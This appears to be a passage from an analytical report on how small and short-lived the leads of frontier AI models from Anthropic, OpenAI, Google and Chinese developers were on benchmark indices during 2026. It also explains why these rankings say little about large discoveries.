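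GPT-5.5 Pro's lead nearly disappeared in less than seven weeks. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.0, 0.3 points behind. The best score had risen by about 14 points over the year to April 2026, and at that pace a 5-point gain takes about four months. The gap narrowed in less than half that time because Anthropic's previous model was a poor guide to the one it was about to release.

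Release dates alone can produce leads of a similar size. Suppose two equal developers both improve by 14 points a year and take turns releasing a model every seven weeks. Each new model would start about 2 points ahead of the rival's latest one.

Developers also hold first place for longer than single models do. By these estimates, OpenAI held it from December 2025 until at least June 2026, replacing its own leading model three times. Its 0.3-point lead over Anthropic in February was too small to show that it was really ahead.

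### October and November 2026

On 23 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with scores of 169 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166, the closest Google had come to the top since February.

Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 when it was released on 9 November, 5 points above the previous record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that this was more than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted, but caution that it is a single data point.

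Epoch AI had also changed its statistical method so it could estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72 per cent chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99 per cent chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which had scored 166 in October. If errors are roughly normal, a 3-point lead with 99 per cent certainty implies a standard error of about 1.3 points for the difference between two models. Fable 5.2's 5-point lead would then be too large to attribute to measurement error, provided its score is about as precise.

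Lee's earlier estimate, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. By October, both scores had risen, and the lead had grown from 2 points to 3. Lee also scored the models by subject and found Fable 5.1 ahead by 3 points on software engineering, although GPT-6 Astra led on math.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within about a week of Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the top two models on the ECI. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A model can rank first on the ECI without being able to do a particular job.

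### Other rankings

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index based on nine evaluations of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. In the version of 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 5.5 a score of 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, GPT-6.1 Sol 55 and Gemini 4 Argon 50. The order agrees with the ECI, and the top developer's lead over the second was again very small.

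Fable 5.2 scored 65 on this index, according to O'Shei's *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 17 November, places GPT-6.2 Astra second, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, which puts it at about 62. Anthropic's lead was therefore about 3 points. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. On both indices, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level in October and Anthropic was clearly ahead after Fable 5.2, but its lead was not out of proportion to earlier ones.

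The size of a lead can depend more on the choice of tests than on the models. When Artificial Analysis replaced or upgraded several of its tests in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. Six models from five developers each led at least one of the nine evaluations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) published a third ranking in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, with GPT-6.2 Astra first. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and finance.

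A model's score also depends on how much is spent on each task. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. Fable 5.2 scored 65, taking an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, as O'Shei reports, compared with about $10 for Opus 5.5 in October. Part of Fable 5.2's lead may therefore come from computing longer on each answer.

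### Why model rankings are weak evidence about tails

Only four companies appear in the table of ECI leads, and only OpenAI and Google took first place. If the seven leads were independent and exponentially distributed, we could estimate their true mean to within about 38 per cent, but they are not independent, because several models appear in more than one row. Four developers are also too few for the lead to depend mainly on the tail.

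A model combines gains from new training methods, better data, more computation and many small corrections, so it is not a single draw. If dozens of gains multiply, their logarithms add, and the sum varies much less in proportion to its size than a single logarithm does, unless the variance is infinite. Two models could therefore be close even if the individual discoveries in them had a fairly heavy tail.

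A discovery that all developers use gives none of them a lead over the others. The Transformer has an estimated gain of 352×, but it adds nothing to the lead of one Transformer model over another. A large discovery can show up in a ranking only while its finder keeps it from rivals, so the small leads since 2024 are compatible with large discoveries that spread quickly.

A developer with far more resources than its rivals can lead without having made a better discovery. In the August data, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored 153.2, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that six leading Chinese companies together earn roughly a tenth as much from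 AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Given that gap in resources, a six-month delay would be unsurprising even if researchers in both countries had equally good ideas.

Developers also decide when a model enters the rankings and how to prepare it for them. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, almost two weeks later. By comparison, the median stay at the top is about seven weeks. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes some models look more capable than they are.

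The strongest models may not be in the rankings. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If one company holds back more than the other, the public lead could understate the real one, or the company in second place could be ahead.
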